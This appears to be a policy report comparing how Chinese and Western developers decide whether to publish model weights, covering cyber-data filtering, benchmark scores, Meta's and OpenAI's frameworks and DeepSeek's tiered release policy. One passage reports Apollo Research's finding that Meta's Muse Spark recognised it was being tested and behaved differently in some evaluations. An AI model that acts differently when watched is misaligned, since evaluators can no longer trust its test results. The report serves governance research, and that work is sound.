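Moonshot applied its filter later in training than *Deep Ignorance* did. The company built K3.1 Pro on top of Kimi K3, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, so the new model started with any hacking knowledge K3 already had. The filter could only limit what K3.1 Pro learned afterwards.

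Moonshot compared the released model with a similar version that it had trained without these precautions. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unfiltered version succeeded at 90.5% of tasks and the released model at 81.0%, which doubled the failure rate. The Indian Express reports that the released model still beat its predecessor.

How much protection filtering gives depends on the attack. If an attack needs five steps in a row, each as hard as an average task in the test, and a single failure ends it, the unfiltered model would complete it about 61% of the time and the filtered one about 35%. If the attacker can instead try each task twice, and the attempts are independent, the filtered model's success rate on each task rises to 96%, higher than the unfiltered model's rate with one try. In practice, models tend to fail repeatedly on the same hard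 problems, so retries would help less than that. As with gpt-oss, retries mainly help an attacker who can work undetected.

Moonshot's other cyber scores, which IT之家 reproduced, put the reduction in perspective.

| Model | Moonshot's internal test | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% | not given | not given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released | 81.0% | 74.7% | 20.7% |
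| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 85.7% | not given | not given |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI) | 57.1% | 54.4% | 15.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (closed) | not given | 83.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | not given | 91.0% | 34.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | not given | 100% | 42.4% |

Even after filtering, K3.1 Pro was well ahead of GLM-5.3 on all three tests, and Z.AI had held back GLM-5.3 in August because of its hacking skills. Kimi K3 had scored 32% on ExploitBench in an evaluation by government agencies, according to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*. Different testers evaluated the two Kimi models, but that probably doesn't explain all of the rise from 32% to K3.1 Pro's 74.7%. People who downloaded K3.1 Pro very likely got a much better hacking tool than K3, though a worse one than Moonshot could have released.

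Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro meets that standard because the best closed models score higher. The standard is lenient for a downloadable model, since the closed models used for comparison stay on their developers' servers.

The Indian Express noted that nobody had independently verified the results. Outsiders can now test the released weights, but they would also need the unfiltered version to check the effect of filtering.

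### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November and published the weights 16 days later. The company removed exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, among other subjects, from training, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放* reports that Tencent kept material on repairing flaws and on writing proofs of concept, which are short programs that demonstrate that a flaw is real.

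Defensive material is hard to separate from offensive material because a program that triggers a flaw is often the first part of a working attack. Hy4 could learn to attack from the defensive material that Tencent left in, much as training GLM-5.3 to find flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

Two of Tencent's security laboratories, Xuanwu and Keen, audited the model and found no obvious offensive risk. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company also tested the model on biology and concluded that it could not make harmful experiments meaningfully easier. Tencent released the weights with a system card containing the cyber and biology results.

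The launch reports include no comparison like Moonshot's between filtered and unfiltered versions, so a finding of low risk could mean either that the filter worked or that Hy4 would not have been very good at hacking even without the filter.

The filter's value is more doubtful because Tencent had already released a preview of Hy4 with the same 770 billion parameters. It published the preview on Hugging Face on 28 August, about ten weeks before it announced the cyber filtering. The Standard's *China's Tencent releases new open-source AI model for coding, research tasks* mentions no such filtering in its account of the preview. If the preview lacked it, an attacker could start from that version instead.

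### What defenders lose

Network defenders also rely on penetration testing, and they use reverse engineering to work out what malware does. Tencent filtered out both subjects, which may make Hy4 less useful to defenders as well.

Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has cited Hugging Face's use of the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in, according to Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), which summarises other outlets' reporting. A model trained on filtered data might be less useful for such an investigation, because it could agree to analyse an attacker's commands but misread those of a kind it had rarely seen in training.

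There is little evidence of how much removing offensive material weakens a model's defensive abilities. Alibaba says Qwen4-Max became substantially better at defence even though the company removed such material. Clubic's *Qwen4-Max* reports that in one of Alibaba's tests, the share of tasks in which the model wrote code that both worked and was secure rose to 31.8%, from 22.0% for the previous model, Qwen3.8-Max. But the gain may come from general progress, and an unfiltered Qwen4-Max might have done better still.

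Removing capabilities also affects some defenders more than others. Moonshot argues that open weights help organisations inspect older software that gets little attention. These organisations mainly need a model that can find and repair flaws, which K3.1 Pro can probably still do. Specialists who investigate intrusions or simulate attacks lose more, unless the developer gives them a separate version, as Mistral did for selected partners.

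### Training the skill back in

The resistance measured in *Deep Ignorance* may not carry over to hacking. A model cannot easily deduce the properties of an obscure virus, but much of hacking is programming and patient problem-solving, which Moonshot deliberately kept. K3.1 Pro's 81% fits this explanation. Someone who wanted the full skill would have to add the missing part, and Moonshot's unfiltered version, a closely related model, reached 90.5%.

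However, some evidence suggests that retraining open-weight models for harmful use can be difficult. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hacking, the model's hacking ability hardly improved. Size is another obstacle. K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, so most individuals could not retrain it.

One capable group could still do it and share the result, since both models' licences allow users to modify and redistribute them. That group could be a security company doing legitimate work, like the biology start-up in METR's example.

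Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that filtering strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but is "not perfect". To show how good the balance is, Moonshot could do as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and privately retrain K3.1 Pro for hacking, then publish how much effort it took to get back to 90.5%.

### Alibaba keeps its flagship closed

Alibaba avoided the retraining problem with Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, by not publishing the weights. It launched the model only through its own services, on 16 November 2026. Customers cannot fine-tune the hosted model, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026).

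Withholding the weights is the strongest restraint a developer can show short of not offering the model, because Alibaba keeps all the controls of hosted access. Alibaba also filtered the training data by the purpose of each task, keeping material on detecting and fixing flaws and removing material on attacks, according to Singh (2026), in *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards*. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026) reports that the company's own experts judged its safeguards against offensive use to have improved significantly. Clubic points out that all these checks were internal.

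Commercial interest is a more likely reason than safety for keeping the weights, though. Alibaba began closing its best models in September 2025 with Qwen3-Max, more than a year before this launch. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) connects the change to a target of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. A company that wants to sell access to a model has an obvious reason not to let competitors host it. Alibaba had also stopped publishing the weights of its newest image and video models, which fear of hacking can hardly explain.

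An announcement Alibaba made in July 2026 fits the revenue explanation less well. The company said it would soon publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a model of the same size, as The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (2026) reported. So Alibaba was willing to release a flagship model's weights only four months before November. It may have made the promise in response to Kimi K3, released days earlier, but something else may have changed by November.

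Alibaba may have withheld Qwen4-Max's weights partly because of export controls that China's commerce ministry proposed in October, which could restrict the use of "world-leading" models abroad. The rules were still a draft, so they did not oblige Alibaba to withhold anything, and the company sold access to the model from Singapore and Virginia. But because Alibaba hosted the model itself, it could still withdraw it from foreign users if the rules took effect.

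Revenue best explains Alibaba's long pattern of keeping its flagships closed, and the draft rules or concern about misuse may have discouraged it from making another exception. TecAdmin, Clubic and ABC Color reported no safety reason for the closed weights in their launch coverage. Alibaba has promised to publish smaller Qwen4 models but has not named sizes or a date. Tests of those models after hostile fine-tuning would be better evidence of how much Alibaba cares about safety than the closed flagship is, because safety and revenue are both reasons to keep the flagship closed.

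## Written release rules of American and European developers

A safety framework should state in advance which test results would keep a model's weights private, which would make a decision like Alibaba's easier for outsiders to judge. In May 2024, several of the largest American and European developers of open-weight models promised to publish such frameworks. Meta and OpenAI have since rewritten theirs, and both companies can now release models that their earlier rules, as worded, would have held back.

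### From a capability to a decision

The hacking rules in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the company's Frontier AI Framework in April 2026, show how a framework turns a test into a decision:

1. Meta names an outcome it wants to prevent. One is a break-in at a normally protected organisation that causes mass casualties or heavy financial loss, and that costs the attacker far less than it would without advanced AI.
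2. It sets a threshold. A model is "High" risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to such an attack, meaning that the model would be a material factor.
3. It tests the model, starting with simple hacking puzzles. If the model has less than a 75% chance of success within ten attempts in every category, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower" and stops there. Otherwise it treats the model as High until harder tests are complete. One example of a High result is a complete attack on a realistic network of several machines that sets off no standard alarms.
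4. It acts on the rating. Meta may deploy a High model only after adding safeguards and confirming that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

The puzzle stage is cautious because a model that solves a puzzle on 13% of independent attempts has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* shows why harder tests are also necessary. Muse Spark, the hosted model that Meta launched in April 2026, succeeded on 65.4% of single attempts at Cybench, a standard set of puzzles, but scored zero on the ten scenarios of CyScenarioBench, a harder test. Meta rated the model's hacking risk moderate or lower.

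Meta has no fixed set of tests and presents many of its figures only as examples. It bases the High rating on "reliable and consistent success", but its example requires only one completed network attack within ten attempts, so two reviewers could both follow the rule and rate the same model differently.

### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by the UK and South Korea, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that they promised to publish frameworks on how they would measure their models' risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not mitigate, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*.

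Digital Watch's *Leading tech companies commit to responsible development of AI* (2024) names Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the original signatories of the Seoul commitments. All six have published model weights, though OpenAI signed more than a year before releasing gpt-oss. Two other signatories, Cohere and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, also publish weights, as does the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.AI. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined later. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, counts 20 signatories, including NVIDIA.

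A company that promises not to deploy a dangerous model without adequate mitigation might keep that promise by hosting the model behind filters and account checks, but break it by publishing the model's weights. Each company writes its own framework, so it also decides what counts as adequate.

The promise to publish is easier to check. The companies had to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and Meta published its first on 3 February. But publishing a framework does not guarantee openness about each model, as the UK lawmakers' complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro showed.

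### Meta's rewritten rule

In its 2025 framework, Meta labelled models in the High risk category "Do not release" and those in the top category, Critical, "Stop". On 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark, Meta changed these labels to "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with Mitigations". The new wording sounds weaker, but it doesn't by itself prove that Meta would have treated any particular model differently, because "Do not release" could also mean "not until we reduce the risk".

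Meta made other parts of the rule stricter. Its main standard had been whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, meaning that the attack essentially depended on the model. A substantial contribution is now enough, so more models should reach High. The framework also covers more models. The old definition included only models that exceeded the most advanced ones in existence, so a developer catching up with its rivals could have exempted itself. The new definition adds models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and models at least as advanced as one Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards.

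Meta now commits that, when it considers publishing a model's weights, it will train the model in the relevant dangerous subject to estimate its maximum capability. The Center for AI Policy had criticised the lack of such a test for Llama 3.1. Meta must also assume that attackers can retrain an open-weight model when judging whether the model's safeguards will hold.

This standard is hard to meet because fine-tuning quickly defeats even the best defences. If Meta applies its rule strictly, it should normally keep a High model's weights private unless it can remove the dangerous ability from the model.

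Meta's numerical example for biology is much less demanding. Meta would accept a model that refused or answered safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of prompts about information that could help someone develop biological weapons. Under typical attacks, the threshold is 40%. These figures may suit a hosted service with several other layers of protection, but not a downloaded model.

As written, Meta's framework avoids the ratchet problem. Meta considers whether a catastrophe would be possible with existing tools but without general-purpose AI, so better open models from rivals do not raise the baseline. But when it assessed Muse Glimmer, Meta relied heavily on comparisons with other open models.

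Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and its director of alignment and risk decide a model's risk rating, and either can approve its deployment. Wang also runs the laboratory that builds the models and supervises the director, so the people who check a model are not independent of those who want to release it. The board oversees the company's compliance. Employees can report violations anonymously, but those reports also go to Wang and the director.

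Meta consults outside experts "where appropriate", but none of them can block a release. One of them, Apollo Research, found that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any other model it had examined. Meta's follow-up found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or informed the launch decision.

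Meta can change the framework without anyone else's approval. It promises to review the document at least once a year, publish each new version and explain the changes.

### OpenAI's rule and the rival exception

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, four months before it released gpt-oss. It had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new version OpenAI would consider releasing a model rated High risk if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and one rated Critical if a rival had already released something similar.

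OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that safety would "increasingly depend on having the right real-world safeguards in place". That makes sense for ChatGPT, but it is a poor reason to relax a limit on open weights, which most of those safeguards cannot protect.

Under OpenAI's exception for rivals' models, each release can justify looser standards for the next. As Fortune describes it, the exception is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, since a rival's release does not make OpenAI's own model less dangerous. The usual defence of marginal testing is weak here if the rival's model is hosted and OpenAI's would be downloadable.

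The new version also has only two levels, High and Critical, instead of four. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, acknowledges that the two lower levels may have had little practical effect but argues that they helped people compare models. Without them, the altered gpt-oss, which was about level with o3 in biology, falls into the same "below High" group as a harmless model.

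The High threshold shaped OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss but did not stop or limit the release, because OpenAI judged that the altered model stayed below it. If High meant roughly the same thing under the earlier rules, gpt-oss would have passed those too. OpenAI invoked the Critical threshold in August 2026, when it had preliminary evidence that Astra, which was not an open-weight release, might have reached that threshold in cybersecurity.

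The table compares the two companies' current rules. Some entries for OpenAI are based on how it handled gpt-oss, which does not oblige it to handle its next open model the same way.

| Question | Meta, since April 2026 | OpenAI, since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Can it publish the weights of a High model? | Only if safeguards that withstand retraining reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Possibly, after appropriate steps to reduce the danger |
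| Can it publish the weights of a Critical model? | Same condition as for High | It would consider this if a rival had released a similar model |
| Who decides? | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk | OpenAI, after a review by its Safety Advisory Group in the case of gpt-oss |
| Does it test modified versions? | It commits to doing so before publishing weights | It did so for gpt-oss |
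| Does an outsider check? | Where Meta considers it appropriate | Three parties reviewed the gpt-oss method, and OpenAI declined some of their advice |
| Can it change the rule alone? | Yes, with a published explanation | Yes, as it did in 2025 |

OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and described it as including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI can drop these extra practices because the law does not require them.

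### Muse Spark: a rating that kept weights private

Meta's decision to withhold the weights of Muse Spark is the clearest case of a risk rating affecting an open release. Two days before the model's launch, Axios reported that Meta planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually, but first wanted to keep some parts proprietary and make sure the open versions did not add new levels of safety risk.

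Meta's tests indicated that, without safeguards, Muse Spark would probably count as High risk for chemical and biological weapons. Meta added refusals, detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring, then released the model only in its own products. With these protections, Muse Spark refused in 98% of the BioTIER tests, but none of the protections would have worked reliably on a downloaded copy.

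In a June interview reported in Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026), Wang said that Meta had many ways to reduce these risks in a product, and that doing so was "much harder" with an open-source model. Financial Express' *Alexandr Wang says Meta will offer AI health* paraphrases him as saying that the biological findings led directly to the decision to keep the model closed.

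Meta tested whether Muse Spark could help attackers overcome the obstacles that normally stop them and compared it with three unnamed open models. The best of these scored 56.3 on biological threats, compared with 50.0 for Muse Spark, and the two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an operation. Muse Spark led only on chemical threats, by 66.7 to 53.3. Meta still rated it High, which suggests that the company did not excuse the danger because a similar model was already available. Meta might have decided differently if it had considered only the risk Muse Spark added beyond existing models.

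Meta probably had reasons besides safety for keeping the model closed. It also wanted a model of its own for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Thomas Randall, an analyst quoted in Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg paid $14billion for Alexandr Wang's AI*, said the company needed a reliable proprietary model. By October, Wang was saying that Meta usually kept its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The biological rating is still a credible part of the explanation, because Meta documented it in April, before Wang used it to defend the closed release.

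Meta's position changed quickly. In July it could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 would rate High without safeguards. On 10 August, Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Spark Open followed in October, with extra safety training.

If Muse Spark Open still reached High without safeguards, Meta's rule allowed the release only if the safeguards could withstand retraining, and extra refusal training alone is unlikely to achieve that. If Muse Spark Open did not reach High, Meta must have reduced the model's dangerous abilities or obtained evidence that ruled out its July concern.

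The framework commits Meta to updating its safety report promptly when it moves a model from hosted access to open release, and that report should include test results after hostile fine-tuning. But Meta promises only to publish its reports "in a timely manner", not before launch. The first Muse Spark report is dated 28 April, 20 days after the model came out. If Meta waits that long with an open-weight model, outsiders cannot examine the evidence until people have downloaded the weights.

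## Commitments and release policies of Chinese developers

Chinese developers' release rules matter far beyond China. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) found that 63% of new fine-tuned or derivative models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were built on a Chinese model. Chinese companies had been making general safety promises since 2024, but DeepSeek, the best known of them, did not publish a rule for keeping weights private until 3 December 2026, and the document was gone from its website a day later.

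### The early promises

Zhipu (now Z.AI) was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories of the Seoul commitments. The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI came out in 2026, about a year or more after the commitments' February 2025 deadline. Z.AI's two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights fits the framework's advice on gradual release.

In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu, signed domestic safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed industry body. They promised, among other things, to red-team their models and to be open about what the models can and cannot do. The commitments are general enough that a company can keep them without deciding which test results would stop it from publishing a model's weights.

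Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, addressed that question more directly in their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. DeepSeek drew on version 2.0 for its own policy, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site 观察者网. DeepSeek took five "red lines" from the framework, meaning levels of risk that a developer should not cross. Each depends on where the model runs, who might misuse it and what the model enables that person to do.

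The first of these differs between a monitored service and a private copy, so a red line can rule out publishing a model's weights while allowing hosted access.

### DeepSeek's testing record

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published detailed safety results in *Nature* that September. *Chapter 10 of DeepSeek-R1*, an unofficial summary of the paper, lists six standard safety benchmarks and an in-house test with 28 subcategories. It reports that R1 did about as well as leading models on the general benchmarks but was weak on intellectual property.

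DeepSeek compared its R1 and V3 models with OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both DeepSeek models scored slightly above average for safety, according to the news site Parameter, but DeepSeek rated R1 "relatively unsafe" without additional risk controls. All the models gave more harmful answers when testers tried to trick them, and the open models were the most vulnerable.

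The additional controls were keyword filters and a separate model that reviewed conversations for risk. Neither protects a downloaded copy, so the less reassuring result applies to the published weights.

DeepSeek made at least some of these comparisons too late to affect the release, since Anthropic did not launch Claude 3.7 Sonnet until February 2025. DeepSeek may have run other tests earlier. The results Parameter describes also measure how often the models gave unsafe answers, not how much a determined attacker could get from them.

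In December 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2, which it presented as competitive with the best US models, though slightly behind. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, by Shakeel Hashim, found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the system card. Hashim thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous but argued that DeepSeek should have tested it anyway. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all warned that their own models were close to helping novices develop biological weapons, so a developer just behind them had good reason to check.

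Hashim acknowledged that DeepSeek may have tested V3.2 without publishing the results. There is some evidence that the company tests in private. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, cite a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The report relied on unnamed sources and did not establish when DeepSeek ran the evaluation or what it covered, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek tested V3.2. Chang and Hsiao add that Beijing's caution encourages companies to keep information about AI risks confidential, so a developer that publishes no results may not have neglected testing.

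A developer can still stop a release because of a private test, but outsiders cannot judge how good the test was. Testing privately also does little to fulfil the promise of openness DeepSeek made a year before V3.2.

Like DeepSeek, other Chinese developers published little about safety testing. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), an article on a Bulgarian news site, cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Nine leading Chinese companies had published safety test results for only 3.6% of the 857 models counted, or about 31. If the count includes many small variants of the same model, the percentage probably makes the companies' record look worse than it was. But even 31 is a small number for nine companies over several years.

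DeepSeek became more open in 2026. It previewed V4 in April, according to DT Next's *AI Hegemony*, and later commissioned Concordia AI to assess a version called V4-Pro-0813. Concordia AI published the assessment on 25 November. If "0813" means 13 August, following the date format in DeepSeek's earlier model names, the assessment appeared about 15 weeks after that version. It gave existing users more information but came too late for anyone deciding in August whether to download the model.

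### What the December 2026 policy requires

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic" risks on the evening of 3 December. The fullest account is 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, on the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. On 4 December 观察者网 noticed that the file was no longer on DeepSeek's site and relied on copies users had saved. DeepSeek may have removed it to make corrections or because it had changed its mind, so it is uncertain whether the rules are in force. The press accounts agree on most of the rules.

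The policy covers four risk areas:

- Cyberattacks, especially on a large scale.
- Chemical and biological weapons, including whether a model makes them easier to design, obtain or use.
- Harmful manipulation, in which a model persuades or deceives large numbers of people or a few powerful decision-makers.
- Loss of control, in which a system departs from its intended goals and people can no longer control it.

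DeepSeek's list includes manipulation, which was not a category in Meta's rating of Muse Glimmer or OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. However, manipulation is harder to measure than success at a hacking puzzle.

DeepSeek assesses open-weight release separately from access through its website or API. In each risk area, it asks what the model can do, whether the model tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that kind of release reduce the risk enough. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. This distinction is useful for judging the risk of loss of control, but less useful for judging misuse, because someone with the weights can train the model to behave differently.

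DeepSeek then compares the model with reference groups of open-weight and frontier models and assigns it a level in each risk area.

| Level | How the model compares in one risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release and explicit approval by an internal ethics committee |
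| L3 | Level with or above the frontier | Red-line analysis showing a safety margin, which DeepSeek documents internally, and committee approval |

At L2, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company says it will not proceed with that release. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists alternatives such as pausing the release, switching to another version or removing the dangerous ability.

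The accounts differ slightly on when DeepSeek requires tests without guardrails. 观察者网 and 刘 report that it requires them for every model it plans to publish, while 程 and IT之家 list them as a condition for L2. Either way, "guardrails" appears to mean the filters on DeepSeek's service. Testing without them shows how a newly downloaded copy behaves, but not what an attacker could do by retraining it. None of the accounts mentions hostile fine-tuning, which OpenAI used on gpt-oss and Meta now promises to use before publishing weights.

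That omission could lead DeepSeek to put a model in the wrong level. If DeepSeek compared the ordinary version of a model with other open models, refusals could hide the model's abilities, as they did for gpt-oss-120b in biology, and DeepSeek could place it in L1. An attacker who removed the refusals would then have an L2 or L3 model that had received only the usual assessment. DeepSeek could avoid this by basing the level on a version that does not refuse.

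### One model through the three levels

Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that gets the following scores on tests of dangerous ability. The numbers are invented, and a higher score means a more capable model.

| Risk area | Best open-weight model | Frontier | New model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 85 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 55 | 80 | 50 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 65 | 75 | 60 | L1 |
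| Loss of control | 50 | 70 | 45 | L1 |

With a cyber score of 70, the model needs more work before DeepSeek can publish it. If that score were also below 60, the model would be at L1 in every area, and DeepSeek could publish it after the usual assessment. DeepSeek can't publish only the harmless parts of the weights, so in practice the highest level in any area applies to the whole release.

DeepSeek now has to carry out a red-line analysis for hacking. Suppose the red line is crossed if untrained people can use the model to complete at least half of a set of simulated attacks, and in the test they complete 20%, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points. The committee then approves the release, and DeepSeek offers hosted access for a few weeks before publishing the weights.

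If further training instead raises the cyber score to 88, the model reaches L3. The default is then to keep the weights private unless DeepSeek can show a safety margin below the red line of 50%. If people still complete only 20% of the attacks, the upper end of the estimate is 30%, well below the red line, so DeepSeek could record the gap as its safety margin and publish the weights. If they complete 45%, the upper end is above the red line, so there is no margin and the weights should stay private.

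A result of 35% would be harder to judge because the upper end would be 45%, just below the line, and the reported rules do not specify how large a margin must be. 程 also lists measuring the margin among the policy's unsolved problems.

A model's level can also change even if the model doesn't. If a rival publishes an open-weight model that scores 75 for hacking, DeepSeek's version that scores 70 drops from L2 to L1 and no longer needs committee approval. If a US company raises the frontier to 95, the version that scores 88 drops from L3 to L2.

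DeepSeek's policy partly addresses this ratchet problem in two ways. Its red lines depend on the harm a model could enable, so they should not move when a rival releases a better model. DeepSeek also says it will record each release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution. The protection is weakest at L1, where the accounts mention no red-line analysis. If the best open model is already dangerous, DeepSeek could release a slightly weaker one without doing that analysis.

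### Who sets the baseline and who approves

DeepSeek conducts its own assessment, and none of the press accounts names the models in its two reference groups. The choice of reference models could decide which level a new model is assigned. On ExploitBench, a new model that scored 85% would be at L3 if Claude Fable 5.1 (83%) represented the frontier, but at L2 if GPT-6 Astra (100%) did. The choice of tests also matters, because a model can lead at finding flaws but trail at exploiting them.

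L2 would probably have applied to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which beat GLM-5.3 at hacking but trailed the closed models. DeepSeek may also have built a model in that range, since its V4.1-Flash-1017 outscored the released K3.1 Pro in Moonshot's internal test. If DeepSeek follows its policy, the committee could soon have real decisions to make.

L3 becomes harder to reach as the best closed models improve. A developer that always stays a few months behind them could release increasingly dangerous models without ever facing the strictest rule. The red-line analysis at L2 would then be the main check on those models.

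According to Actualno, DeepSeek says the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. Some judgement is unavoidable, since nobody has settled how much help from a model is too much. But experts can disagree about the same result, and DeepSeek could interpret a red line more loosely when it wants to release a model.

DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. Its members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. 刘 reports that the committee must approve any open-weight release at L2 or above. This spreads responsibility more widely than Meta's rules, which let either of two executives approve a deployment. However, the committee includes people from the teams that build the model and turn it into products, and it invites outside experts only when it considers them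 necessary. The accounts do not mention a veto for the safety team.

Concordia AI, an outside organization, helped write the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines and assessed V4-Pro for the company. Its familiarity with the framework should make its tests more relevant, but a second assessor that had no part in writing the red lines would be better placed to notice if they were too lenient.

### What outsiders can verify

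DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model, and a technical report when it considers one appropriate. Each card should state that the company assessed the model under the policy, list the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and give the reasons for the release decision. That would be a large improvement on V3.2's system card, but a summary may still leave out the model's level, the reference models and the size of any safety margin.

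Once the weights are public, outsiders can check some of this by running the same tests on DeepSeek's model and other open models. They may find that a model described as L1 was really L2, but by then the release can't be undone. Xiaojian Li of Fangcun AI told Global Times, in *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, that open weights give independent researchers more opportunity for scrutiny than closed systems do. His company had just assessed DeepSeek's version 4.1 without relying on DeepSeek's own tests.

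The L3 safety margin is much harder to check because DeepSeek only has to document it internally. OpenAI similarly kept its biology thresholds for gpt-oss private. DeepSeek may have a good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but it could still give the full analysis to an outside reviewer and publish the reviewer's conclusion before releasing the weights.

Outsiders will also struggle to judge DeepSeek's motives. 刘 questions whether a company will enforce its own safety rules when they conflict with its commercial interests. Conversely, a developer that wants to be the only seller of access to its best model could cite L3 as the reason for keeping the weights. DeepSeek says in the policy that it remains committed to open weights, which makes that less likely, but Alibaba's history shows that a company's position can change.

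DeepSeek also says it will keep assessing models after release and investigate unexpected results. Since it can't correct downloaded copies, what it learns about open-weight models will mainly help it make decisions about later ones.

### Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent, MiniMax and Xiaomi

Meinhardt and colleagues point out that DeepSeek is only one of more than a dozen Chinese organisations that publish powerful models. Some of the others have taken stronger measures with particular models than DeepSeek has so far reported. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max's weights private, Moonshot measured how much its filter reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, and Tencent released Hy4 with cyber and biology results. These actions are better evidence of the companies' conduct than a written policy, but they don't commit the companies to doing the same with future models.

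Practice can change quickly even within one company. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), and released it for download later that month, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). Neither article links the gap to safety testing. Three months later, Moonshot filtered hacking material out of K3.1 Pro's training.

There is less evidence about MiniMax and Xiaomi, which also publish model weights. A 观察者网 list of Chinese companies that had recently limited their models' hacking abilities named Alibaba and Tencent but not MiniMax or Xiaomi. The list also omitted Moonshot, which had set such limits, and it does not show whether MiniMax and Xiaomi test their models privately.

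Chinese developers had meanwhile been relaxing the restrictions in their licences. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Alibaba limited some Qwen 2.5 models to research use in 2024, and that DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3. Both companies released their next major models, Qwen3 and R1, under standard licences that allow almost any use.

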